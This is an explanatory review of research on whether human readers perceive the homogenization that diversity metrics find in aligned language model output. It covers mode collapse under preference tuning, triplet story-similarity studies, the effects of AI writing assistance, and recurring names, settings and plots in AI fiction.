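# Do Human Readers Perceive the Homogenization That Diversity Metrics Find in Aligned Language Model Output?

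## How alignment training narrows output, and two ways to check for it

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Before a company releases a model as a public assistant, like ChatGPT or Claude, it trains the model further to make its responses useful, polite and safe. Researchers call this alignment training, and since the early 2020s they have reported that, as a side effect, texts from an aligned model, or from people writing with its help, tend to resemble one another more than texts by unaided human writers do. Homogenization is the usual name for this rise in similarity across texts by different authors, or from different requests, relative to a stated baseline.

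Most of the evidence that alignment training narrows output comes from automatic metrics, which score how much a collection of texts varies. But people usually read one story or one answer at a time, so a drop in a diversity score does not show whether readers perceive any loss. Researchers who have asked readers have reached different conclusions.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a neural network on trillions of words, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues any text in the manner of its training data. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as a web page might.

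Two stages of alignment training then turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers assemble example requests with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In preference tuning, people or other AI systems compare responses to the same request, and developers train the model toward the kind these judges prefer. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the judges' choices as a numerical score, then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Many recent pipelines add a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

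Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few kinds of output when many would be acceptable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, give the example of repeatedly asking for a summer trip destination in the United States. A base model may name many places, while its aligned counterpart often settles on one. They measured the effect on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, by drawing ten responses to each of a set of open-ended requests and grouping those that gave essentially the same answer. The base model averaged 8.13 distinct answers out of ten and the aligned model 2.58. A reward model scored the aligned model higher on quality, at 7.62 compared with 1.28 for the base model.

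### Why rewarding preferred answers concentrates output

Maximizing expected reward is part of why alignment training narrows output. Suppose that a model after SFT names Yellowstone and Acadia equally often, and that the reward model gives Yellowstone 1.0 and Acadia 0.9. If training only maximizes expected reward, the best policy is to name Yellowstone every time, because Acadia scores 0.1 lower and the objective doesn't reward variety.

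Developers know this and usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The quantity that training maximizes is then the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\cdot e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π_SFT(y) is the response's probability under the SFT model and r(y) is its reward. With β at 0.05, a value from published work, Yellowstone becomes e² or about 7.4 times as likely as Acadia, and an even split turns into 88% against 12%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the point generally: the pressure toward collapse comes from the expected-reward goal itself, and the penalty only pushes back.

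Annotators' preferences also push output toward the conventional. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes a 2025 result from Zhang and colleagues that annotators choosing among equally correct responses tend to prefer the one a base model would have been more likely to produce. Even a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would inherit this bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites the same preference for familiar text as a root cause of mode collapse. Annotators also have little chance to perceive homogenization, because they compare two responses to one request without seeing the thousands of others the model gives, so a response loses nothing by being the usual one.

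Collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports model and dataset combinations whose output varied more than the text it was supposed to match.

### Where in training the variety goes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment, on models now several generations old, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the version after SFT and the version after RLHF. The RLHF summaries of a given post varied much less on two metrics, one that counts distinct word sequences and one that compares meanings. A third metric, which measures contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. When they took one summary per post and scored these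 as a set, the RLHF summaries still varied less, but by a much smaller margin. They interpreted this remaining gap as a sign that RLHF biases a model toward one style regardless of the request.

Two of their results complicate the arithmetic above. Raising the penalty for drift should have restored some diversity, but it lowered diversity further. In initial tests on general instructions rather than summaries, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between the versions. They attributed this to their metrics, which suit short texts.

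More recently, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to find where in training diversity is lost. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, they used Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes a copy from every training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarization to fiction, and followed three versions of the model. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT data came from two other AI models. "Instruct" answers directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

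| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages and ended with nearly the same diversity, but Think lost almost all of it at SFT, while Instruct lost a large share at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues connect the difference to the training data, since examples from two teacher models have little variety. The comparison is somewhat confounded because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the 38% for Instruct is what remained after a partial recovery.

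Other studies attribute more of the narrowing to preference tuning. In story writing, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, found that SFT hardly changed the diversity of an earlier OLMo model, while DPO reduced the variety of its sentence structures but increased the variety of its vocabulary. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that Olmo 3's stories resembled one another less after SFT than after DPO or reinforcement learning. Preference tuning therefore seems to contribute regularly to the narrowing, though SFT on narrow data can remove most of the variety before preference tuning begins.

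### What "variety" refers to

Some disagreements in this literature come from measuring different things. Within-text variety is the range of words or ideas inside one text. Set-level diversity is how much the texts in a collection differ from one another, so it can't be seen in a single text. A story may have a rich vocabulary and still share its plot with nine others. Karouzos and colleagues found a related split in fiction from the Think version. The stories' score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

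The measured loss of diversity also depends on how responses are collected. A researcher can gather many responses to one request or one response to each of many requests, and Kirk and colleagues found a much larger loss with the first method. Repetition within one model also differs from convergence between models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, scored fifteen open models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures. Each model's responses grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, but different models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly between models. Different models can still converge on specific details. When Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked models from four developers for a story with no further instructions, about half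 of the 20,000 stories contained a lighthouse.

The commonest set-level metric is mean pairwise similarity. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with related meanings near one another. The embedding similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. For a set of K texts with embeddings e₁ to e_K, the metric averages this over every pair:

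$$\bar{S} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Diversity is then 1 − S̄. Ten texts make 45 pairs.

An invented example shows how this number can differ from readers' opinions. Ten people each write a story about a letter that arrives late, and an AI model writes ten more. The human stories all have different plots, and every pair has a similarity of 0.3, so the mean is also 0.3. In eight of the AI stories, the letter comes from a dead grandmother and reconciles two sisters. The 28 pairs among those eight stories each have a similarity of 0.8, and the other 17 pairs each have a similarity of 0.4. The mean for the AI stories is (28 × 0.8 + 17 × 0.4) / 45, or about 0.65.

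Now twenty readers each receive one story and rate its originality from 1 to 7. Every AI story gets a 6, and no human story gets more than a 5. The grandmother's letter is a neat and touching idea to anyone who reads it once. The metric correctly shows that the AI set is narrower, and the readers have not misjudged the stories in front of them. Only someone who read several of the AI stories could notice that the sisters recur.

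### Four ways to ask a reader

The findings of a reader study thus depend heavily on the task. In the simplest task, the one in the example, each reader rates a single text. An originality rating then reflects how novel that text seems to someone who has not seen the others, so it cannot show whether the set as a whole has narrowed.

A study can instead measure perceived similarity by asking readers to compare texts. Qiu and colleagues had annotators rate pairs of responses on a five-point scale. D K and Hatzel gave annotators a reference story and two candidates and asked which candidate had the closer narrative. Tasks like these let readers see the repetition, but few readers compare texts this way outside a study. The tasks also scale poorly. Guo and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant, note that people struggle to judge diversity in sets of more than ten sentences.

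Asking readers to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text tests a different skill, recognizing the house style of AI assistants (their recurring wording, tone and layout). If readers can do this reliably, that implies the AI texts share some traits. But a reader could identify every AI story by its phrasing without noticing that the plots repeat, and could misjudge who wrote a single story even if many near-copies of it exist.

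Finally, researchers can ask people what keeps recurring after months of ordinary reading. This comes closest to how someone would normally encounter homogenization, and the lighthouses are the kind of detail a regular reader might report. It is also the least controlled method, because nobody has fixed what these people read, and they are more likely to remember an odd name than a common sentence shape.

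### Three answers

Some researchers argue that readers can see the narrowing when given a suitable task. D K and Hatzel consider direct ratings of creativity error-prone and inconsistent, and think choosing between two candidate stories is easier and less subjective. In their study, annotators mostly matched a model's story with another model's story, even when a human story on the same prompt was available. D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, close to what an individual might write but without the variety found across many people.

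Others hold that readers miss the loss of diversity and even reward it. The standard reference is Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment on AI-assisted fiction, in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another, reducing what they call collective diversity. Each writer has reason to accept the help and each reader has reason to be pleased, but neither is looking at the whole collection, where the loss occurs. The account of preference tuning above fits this view well, since training relies on judgments of one output at a time, in which the loss is invisible.

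The remaining possible answer is that the metrics exaggerate homogenization. Qiu and colleagues argue that embedding similarity mainly captures shared topic, which two answers to the same question almost always have. In one of their examples, two responses scored 0.852 on embedding similarity, but annotators rated their overall likeness 2 out of 5 because they differed in content, length and layout. They argue that different models make similar points in different words, a distinction lost in a single score. They mainly dispute claims that models are becoming more like one another, and they too find that each model increasingly repeats itself.

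## Experiments in which readers' judgments agree with the metrics

If embedding similarity mostly reflected shared topic, people comparing the texts should find AI stories no closer to one another than human stories on the same topic. D K and Hatzel tested this with triplets, in which annotators pick which of two candidate stories is closer to a reference story. Suppose one model wrote the reference, another model wrote one candidate, and a person wrote the other. If AI stories vary as much as human stories do, and in the same ways, annotators should choose each candidate about half the time.

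### Choosing the closer of two stories

Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) designed the task in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* for a competition among automatic systems. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how similar two stories were on a scale, usually from 1 to 5. Hatzel and colleagues had annotators make a choice instead because it is hard to define the points of a scale so that all annotators use them the same way. Short scales also hide small differences, and people use long ones inconsistently.

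Their guidelines define narrative similarity by a story's abstract theme, course of action and outcome. In their example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. In one candidate story, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it and gives it back. The ring story is the right answer because, as in Anna's story, someone else returns the lost object.

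D K and Hatzel adopted these guidelines with few changes. Annotators knew that all three stories answered the same prompt and had to disregard style, length, character names and concrete setting. The names and lighthouses that recur in AI fiction should therefore have had little influence on their choices.

The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. D K and Hatzel selected 44 prompts with two human stories each, all 200 to 300 words long and with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories on a prompt were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second author had little time to read the first story and steer away from it. Ten models wrote two stories on each prompt. Four were large commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were open models of around 30 billion parameters,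 and three were copies of a small Olmo 3 model from successive stages of its training.

One annotator in India and one in Nigeria independently judged each of 100 triplets, drawn from the human stories and six of the ten models. They chose the same candidate 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In Hatzel and colleagues' competition data, two annotators agreed on only 831 of 1,237 triplets (67%), but those cases were harder because Hatzel and colleagues had kept only triplets on which two language models disagreed.

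| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Candidate chosen more often | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Same model, human | 7 | Same model, 100% | 100% |
| A model | Different model, human | 28 | Different model, 91.1% | 89.3% |
| A model | Same model, different model | 18 | Same model, 88.9% | 88.9% |
| A human | Another human, model | 11 | Model, 72.7% | 100% |
| A human | Two different models | 11 | Not applicable | 72.7% |
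| A model | Two other models | 25 | Not applicable | 76.0% |

The second row is the most informative because its model stories come from different models, just as the human stories come from different people. In 24 of those 28 triplets, both annotators chose the other model's story. Both chose the human story only once, and they split on the remaining three. Annotators also detected repetition within individual models, usually choosing a story by the same model over one by a different model.

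The two annotators agreed on 43 of 46 triplets when a human wrote one candidate and a model wrote the other, but on only 27 of 36 when the candidates came from two different models, neither of which had written the reference. D K and Hatzel take this as further evidence of homogenization, since it is hard to choose between two similar stories. That is plausible, but it would also be hard to choose between two very different stories that were equally far from the reference.

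In a forced choice, an annotator who finds the AI story slightly closer to the reference makes the same choice as one who finds it nearly identical. The 91.1% therefore measures how consistently people perceive the difference and is only weak evidence of its size. The annotators' confidence scores offer a partial check on the size. Nobody used the lowest score, which the guidelines reserved for candidates equally close to the reference.

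### Why a human story can be closer to an AI story than to another human story

The fourth row of the table is odder. When the reference was a human story and the candidates were a second human story and an AI story, annotators chose the AI story in 8 of 11 triplets. Both annotators made the same choice every time, so careless reading doesn't explain the result. But the sample is very small, and a fair coin would give eight or more heads in 11 tosses about 11% of the time.

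The result makes sense if AI stories sit near the middle of the range of human stories. On a map where similar stories are close together, human stories could lie around the edge of a circle, because writers take the prompt in different directions, while AI stories cluster at its center. Every human story would then be one radius from the AI stories. Two human stories separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) radii apart, which is more than one radius when θ is over 60 degrees. If the human stories are spread evenly, this is true of two-thirds of pairs on a circle and three-quarters on the surface of a sphere. A human story would usually be closer to the AI stories than to another human story.

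If this picture is right, the effect should also disappear for models whose stories lie outside the human range. D K and Hatzel found something like that when they used GPT-5 as the judge and kept only its most confident choices. Given a human reference, GPT-5 chose the other human story over an AI story 6.8% of the time when the AI stories came from the large commercial models, 21.6% for the mid-sized open models, and 50.0% for the three versions of the small Olmo model. D K and Hatzel's explanation is that the small model's stories were so unlike human ones that a human reference was about equally far from both candidates.

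*StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of 61,608 human and AI stories on automatically coded narrative features, found a similar arrangement. Human stories were more varied in structure and lay in a rarer, more dispersed region, while AI stories had tidier causes, more linear timelines and more explicit themes. The explicit themes suggest another explanation for the 8 out of 11, since a story that states its theme plainly may be easier to match with almost any reference. In the competition data, annotators marked abstract theme as a significant reason for their choice 98.6% of the time, so an AI candidate could gain from being explicit even if its events were no closer to the reference. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

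### From 100 triplets to 53,240

A hundred triplets are too few to compare particular models, so D K and Hatzel used automatic judges and checked each one against the annotators' choices. GPT-5, reading the triplets directly, agreed with the annotators 81% of the time. In a second method, GPT-5 reduced each story to its theme, events and outcome, and an embedding model measured which candidate's summary was closer to the reference's. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. A small model trained on GPT-5's choices agreed with them 77% of the time.

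The two human annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time, and the better automatic judges agreed with people almost as often. In the most important comparison, where the reference was an AI story and the choice was between a human story and one by a different model, all three automatic methods agreed with people 87.5% to 91.1% of the time. When the reference was a human story and both candidates were AI stories, agreement ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 68.2%. The automatic results are therefore good evidence about whether AI stories cluster together, but weak evidence about which model writes most like a person.

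The 82% is also relevant to Qiu and colleagues' objection to embedding similarity. In this experiment, the embedding covered only a summary of the narrative, and all the stories in a triplet shared a prompt. Under those conditions, the metric and the readers mostly agreed.

D K and Hatzel applied the summary method to 53,240 triplets covering all ten models. When a model wrote the reference, the method chose the human candidate over an AI one only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model. They also computed self-similarity, which is how often the method matched a story to the same writer's second story on the prompt rather than to a story by someone else. Most models scored between 80% and 90%, but Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9% and the SFT version of Olmo scored 62.6%, the lowest of any model. Humans scored 30.8%, though their "second story" was by a different person. The method therefore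 preferred an AI story to a second human story 69.2% of the time. This is close to the annotators' 72.7%, which makes their result more credible even though it comes from only 11 triplets.

The similarity was hard to remove. In one experiment, each model received all the earlier AI stories for a prompt, with instructions to write something as different as possible, but the models' stories still matched one another far more often than they matched human stories. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, reduced the self-similarity of the SFT version of Olmo but hardly affected the preference-tuned versions. The small trained model, the least accurate of the three judges, made the judgments in these tests, and no people took part.

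Two other studies compared human judgments with diversity metrics without using triplets. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, had GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 continue a story many times from different points and counted how often each plot development reappeared. Developments that reappeared less got a higher uniqueness score, and these scores had a correlation of 0.55 with how surprising people found the developments. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, asked three evaluators to rate the diversity of sets of five stories. The evaluators' ranking of several training methods broadly matched the ranking from automatic metrics, though Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspect that poorly written stories lowered the diversity ratings. Their study compared models only with other models, so it did not measure the gap between AI and human writing.

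### Whether the shared prompt creates the similarity

Two stories written from the same prompt may be similar because the prompt names the characters, sets up the conflict and hints at the ending. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raised a general form of this objection to a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who had argued that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues took a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and for comparison used answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity is only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8.

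Many pairs that looked like convergence were thus different ideas presented in similar ways. Some of the effect remained, since Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues add that without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell whether the prompt accounts for most of the measured similarity.

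Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, examined the objection for fiction. The audit covered 51,240 stories from the StoryScope corpus, in which five recent models had each written on the same 10,248 prompts. Payam compared the stories on 213 coded features, such as who narrates and how far the ending resolves the conflict, and computed

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

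Here D_same is the average distance between two models' stories on the same prompt, and D_matched is the average distance when the second model's stories answer different prompts with similar content. The residual convergence index (RCI) would be zero if stories answering the same prompt were no closer than stories answering similar ones. It was 0.409, so same-prompt stories were about 41% closer.

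That gap shrank as the comparison prompts became more alike. Using only the single nearest prompt, Payam got an RCI of 0.250 when the two prompts had to have a similarity of at least 0.75, and 0.174 when the minimum was 0.80. These thresholds left only 690 and 383 prompts, so the change in sample may explain some of the drop. The RCI also depended on how the stories were coded. On 40 prompts and 14 features, it was 0.380 with the corpus's automatic coding and 0.187 with labels that Payam had reviewed by hand, without knowing which model wrote which story. The reviewed labels put same-prompt stories more than twice as far apart as the automatic ones did (0.320 against 0.138), which suggests that a careful reader may notice differences that automatic coding misses.

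The index cannot show how much of the similarity comes from the models, because prompts constrain human writers too. Stories that people wrote on the same prompt would probably also be more alike than stories on merely similar prompts. Payam left out the corpus's human stories because the prompts were derived from them, and concludes that a fair comparison needs human stories written in response to the same prompts.

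In D K and Hatzel's triplets, the reference story and both the human and AI candidates answered the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why annotators matched AI stories with other AI stories 91.1% of the time. D K and Hatzel also built triplets from three different prompts and had GPT-5 judge them. With an AI reference, GPT-5 chose the human candidate up to 31.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.9% when the prompt was shared. The increase is what one would expect if the prompt contributes to the pattern, but GPT-5 still matched AI stories with one another more often than not.

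The human baseline has its own weakness, however. Reddit writers choose prompts that appeal to them and write for an audience that votes, and the minimum of 100 upvotes may have favored stories with an unexpected turn. The models received only the prompt and a word limit. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore reflect the Reddit writers' greater incentive to be distinctive. A stronger test would give human writers the same instructions as the models and keep every story they wrote.

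### Impressions that narrow without any comparison

Homogenization can also appear in readers' reactions when nobody asks them to compare anything. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) used one of these inputs to write its own version of the paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and most edits were small.

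A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the resulting 10,008 paragraphs. Each reader saw ten, with no information about who had written them and no mention of AI, and rated each on 29 attributes of the text and its author, including clarity, confidence, anger, education and age. Röttger and colleagues found that ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less than ratings of the human ones on 22 of the 29 attributes. They compared standard deviations for numerical ratings and entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, for categories such as gender. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

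Readers in this experiment never judged whether two paragraphs were alike. The narrowing in their impressions of the writers emerged only when Röttger and colleagues combined all the ratings, and it would be there even if no reader had noticed it. The researchers' analyses of the paragraphs also confirmed earlier findings that AI makes wording and meaning more uniform. A metric could in principle record differences that have no effect on anyone, but here readers' impressions became more uniform as the texts did.

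The spread in ratings narrowed partly because AI helped the weakest writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence gained 18.3 points with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. AI also shifted paragraphs in a shared direction, toward more optimism and hope and less anger and disgust. Since AI raised average perceived confidence by 7.8 points, some of the narrowing may come from ratings crowding toward the upper end of the scale. The writers would still be no easier to tell apart, but the smaller spread would partly reflect a general improvement.

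The result covers only British political opinion and models from mid-2025, and the writers had little at stake. Röttger and colleagues suggest that people might edit AI text more carefully when their reputation or job depends on it. But writers preferred the narrower AI version to their own in 63% of cases, just over half of the time because it reflected their opinion better.

### What writers notice in their own essays

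Writers have some idea of what they would have written alone, so they can make a comparison that outside readers can't. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use as they liked. In the group with access, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 let it produce much of the essay.

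The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. The reported test statistics imply a gap of roughly half a standard deviation for creativity and about 1.4 for voice. The creativity result is only just significant (p = 0.0385), but the voice result is very unlikely to be due to chance. An embedding analysis was consistent with these ratings. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a region with no human essays, while the light users' essays were spread out much like the control group's. The heavy users were nonetheless as satisfied with their essays as the control group was.

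These writers had not seen one another's essays, so they were reporting that their essays felt unlike them, not that the essays were alike. The two are closely related, since essays cannot all converge and still keep what distinguishes their authors. But the heavy users chose to rely on AI that much, and they may have cared less about the essay or felt less able to write it. They also knew that AI had written much of it, which could lower their sense of voice and creativity whatever the text was like.

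Abdulhai and colleagues addressed the first problem, at least for the text itself, by using 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after receiving expert feedback, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three AI models. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions in the embedding space, while the models' revisions moved them much further and in largely the same direction. Self-selection by students can't explain this pattern, because the models revised every student's draft. However, no readers were asked to rate the revisions.

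The two experiments with writers also found convergence on different positions. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy AI use raised the share of essays that took no side, as classified by GPT-4o, by nearly 70%. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The tasks may explain this difference, since Röttger's writers had to commit to a position before the model wrote anything, while Abdulhai's could give it an open question. AI assistance can therefore make a group's writing more uniform without making its opinions more moderate.

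## Repeated names, settings and plots in AI fiction

D K and Hatzel asked their annotators to ignore character names and concrete settings, but those are probably the details ordinary readers notice most easily. Someone who has read about a lighthouse keeper named Elias can recognize him in another story months later without comparing the two texts. Names and settings are also easy to count, and several groups counted them in 2026.

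### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno wrote five prompts, all close variants of "Write a story," and sent each one 1,000 times to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. A small GPT model then listed the first names, settings and professions in every story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models had used, then applied a statistical cutoff to select the most common. At least one of the resulting eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

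Five of the eleven account for most of that figure. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six, professions such as clockmaker and librarian, each appeared in 1.9% to 6.6% of stories. Of Claude's stories, 56% were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

The 88.3% is partly a result of how Hamilton and Mimno chose the eleven words. They picked words that were common in these same stories, and any large collection would score fairly high on its own most common words. How often the words appear in other writing is a better guide. The table gives occurrences per million words for six of them.

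| Word | AI stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The name "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the AI stories as in 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021, while the everyday word "baker" is only eight times as common. Amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts had rates similar to the novels, so the models are not reproducing either group's word frequencies.

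### A small share of the training data

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of the repetition in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. They trained a classifier to find fiction in the pretraining data, the mostly human-written web text used to train the base model. Some of the eleven words were about twice as common in that fiction as in the rest of the data, but this difference is far too small to explain the repetition.

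The post-training data (the examples used in alignment training) came closer. "Elara" appeared there 108 times per million words, far more than in any human source. But only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories, or 3.8%, contained any of the eleven words. If Olmo reproduced the mix of stories it had learned from, lighthouse keepers would be rare in its output.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the other stories may be the reason. Many were fan fiction with copyrighted characters, and some had adult content. Alignment training may teach a model to avoid both, which would leave the stories about clockmakers and lighthouses as the safe choice. Hamilton and Mimno did not test this, but the share of stories with one of the words does rise through the stages of training, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

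The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty shows that a small share could grow this much. If stories of this kind start as 3.8% of a model's output and the reward model scores them 0.25 above everything else, training with a penalty weight β of 0.05 multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, and they become 85% of the output. The 0.25 is invented, because nobody has measured how reward models score lighthouse stories. The formula also doesn't explain why models from four developers so often write about the same lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno think that all four were probably trained on similar preference data, but only Olmo's is open to inspection.

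### Names on live web pages

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude, ten versions of GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent experts, researchers and protagonists. When asked for a pair of characters, Claude Sonnet 4 named both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its responses. When asked for a single expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its responses. GPT models often chose Elara Voss but did not regularly pair her with another character.

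Brzozowski and Chung argue that the paired names occur together far more often than chance would predict. Their figures for Sonnet 4 support this only weakly. Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of its responses and Marcus Chen in 30%, so the two names would appear together in 18% of responses if they were chosen independently. They appeared together in 23%, which with 30 prompts is a difference of one or two responses. The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus 4, where the pair appeared in 20% of responses and chance predicts 10%.

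Brzozowski and Chung then searched Google for the names and collected 515 pages for the Claude pair, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Both names appeared in the title or description of 460 of them. Because the search targeted these names, that 89% doesn't estimate how common they are on the web. The pages themselves are better evidence, and they show that the models' default names reached publication, whatever prompts the publishers used. A clinic's website listed Elena Vasquez among its staff, with portraits that Brzozowski and Chung traced to a stock photo site. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes presented her and Marcus Chen as its team of experts. On Amazon, the two were recurring protagonists in the work of a pen name with 88 books.

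The names change between model versions. By 2026, the pair had fallen to between 0% and 3% of responses from the newest Claude models. A reader who has learned to recognize Elena Vasquez may therefore not notice the name that replaces it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examined how hard it is to stop models from reusing character names. It covered 44,782 stories written by 20 models in four languages. Its main measure was the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, which averaged 7.3% without any countermeasure. The ordinary popularity of names doesn't explain this repetition. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French registry.

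Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names and forbidding them reduced repetition, but the models began to overuse other names. Google's Gemma, for example, overused "Hemlock." The ban also led models to invent more names, so the share of English-language characters whose names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. A more elaborate method worked much better, reducing the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The model wrote its story with placeholders for names, then proposed five sets of names, and a program rejected names that had already appeared too often.

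### One plot in many countries

Plots can repeat even when names and landmarks differ. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories from each of 236 countries, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The 11,800 stories were full of local symbols, such as fjords in the Norwegian stories and an olive tree in almost all the Palestinian ones.

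Rettberg and Wigers found one dominant underlying plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or returns to it from the city, learns that the community is losing touch with its past, and saves it by reviving a tradition or organizing an event. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the protagonist organizes a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances. In many Norwegian stories, forest spirits deliver the warning and the heroine brings the village together. Some Indian protagonists leave to get an education, but many come back.

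Rettberg and Wigers observe that a single story seems to be about a specific person in a specific situation, but this impression disappears when one reads the stories together. Rettberg read the stories from four countries closely and sampled many others, and found that the content repeated itself after about ten stories from a country. This is unusually direct evidence that a person can perceive the sameness. But Rettberg is a literary scholar who was looking for narrative patterns, and nobody coded all the plots, so there is no percentage to compare with the 88.3%. The study also had no human stories written to the same prompt. A request for a "Norwegian story" may lead people, as well as models, to write about tradition and heritage.

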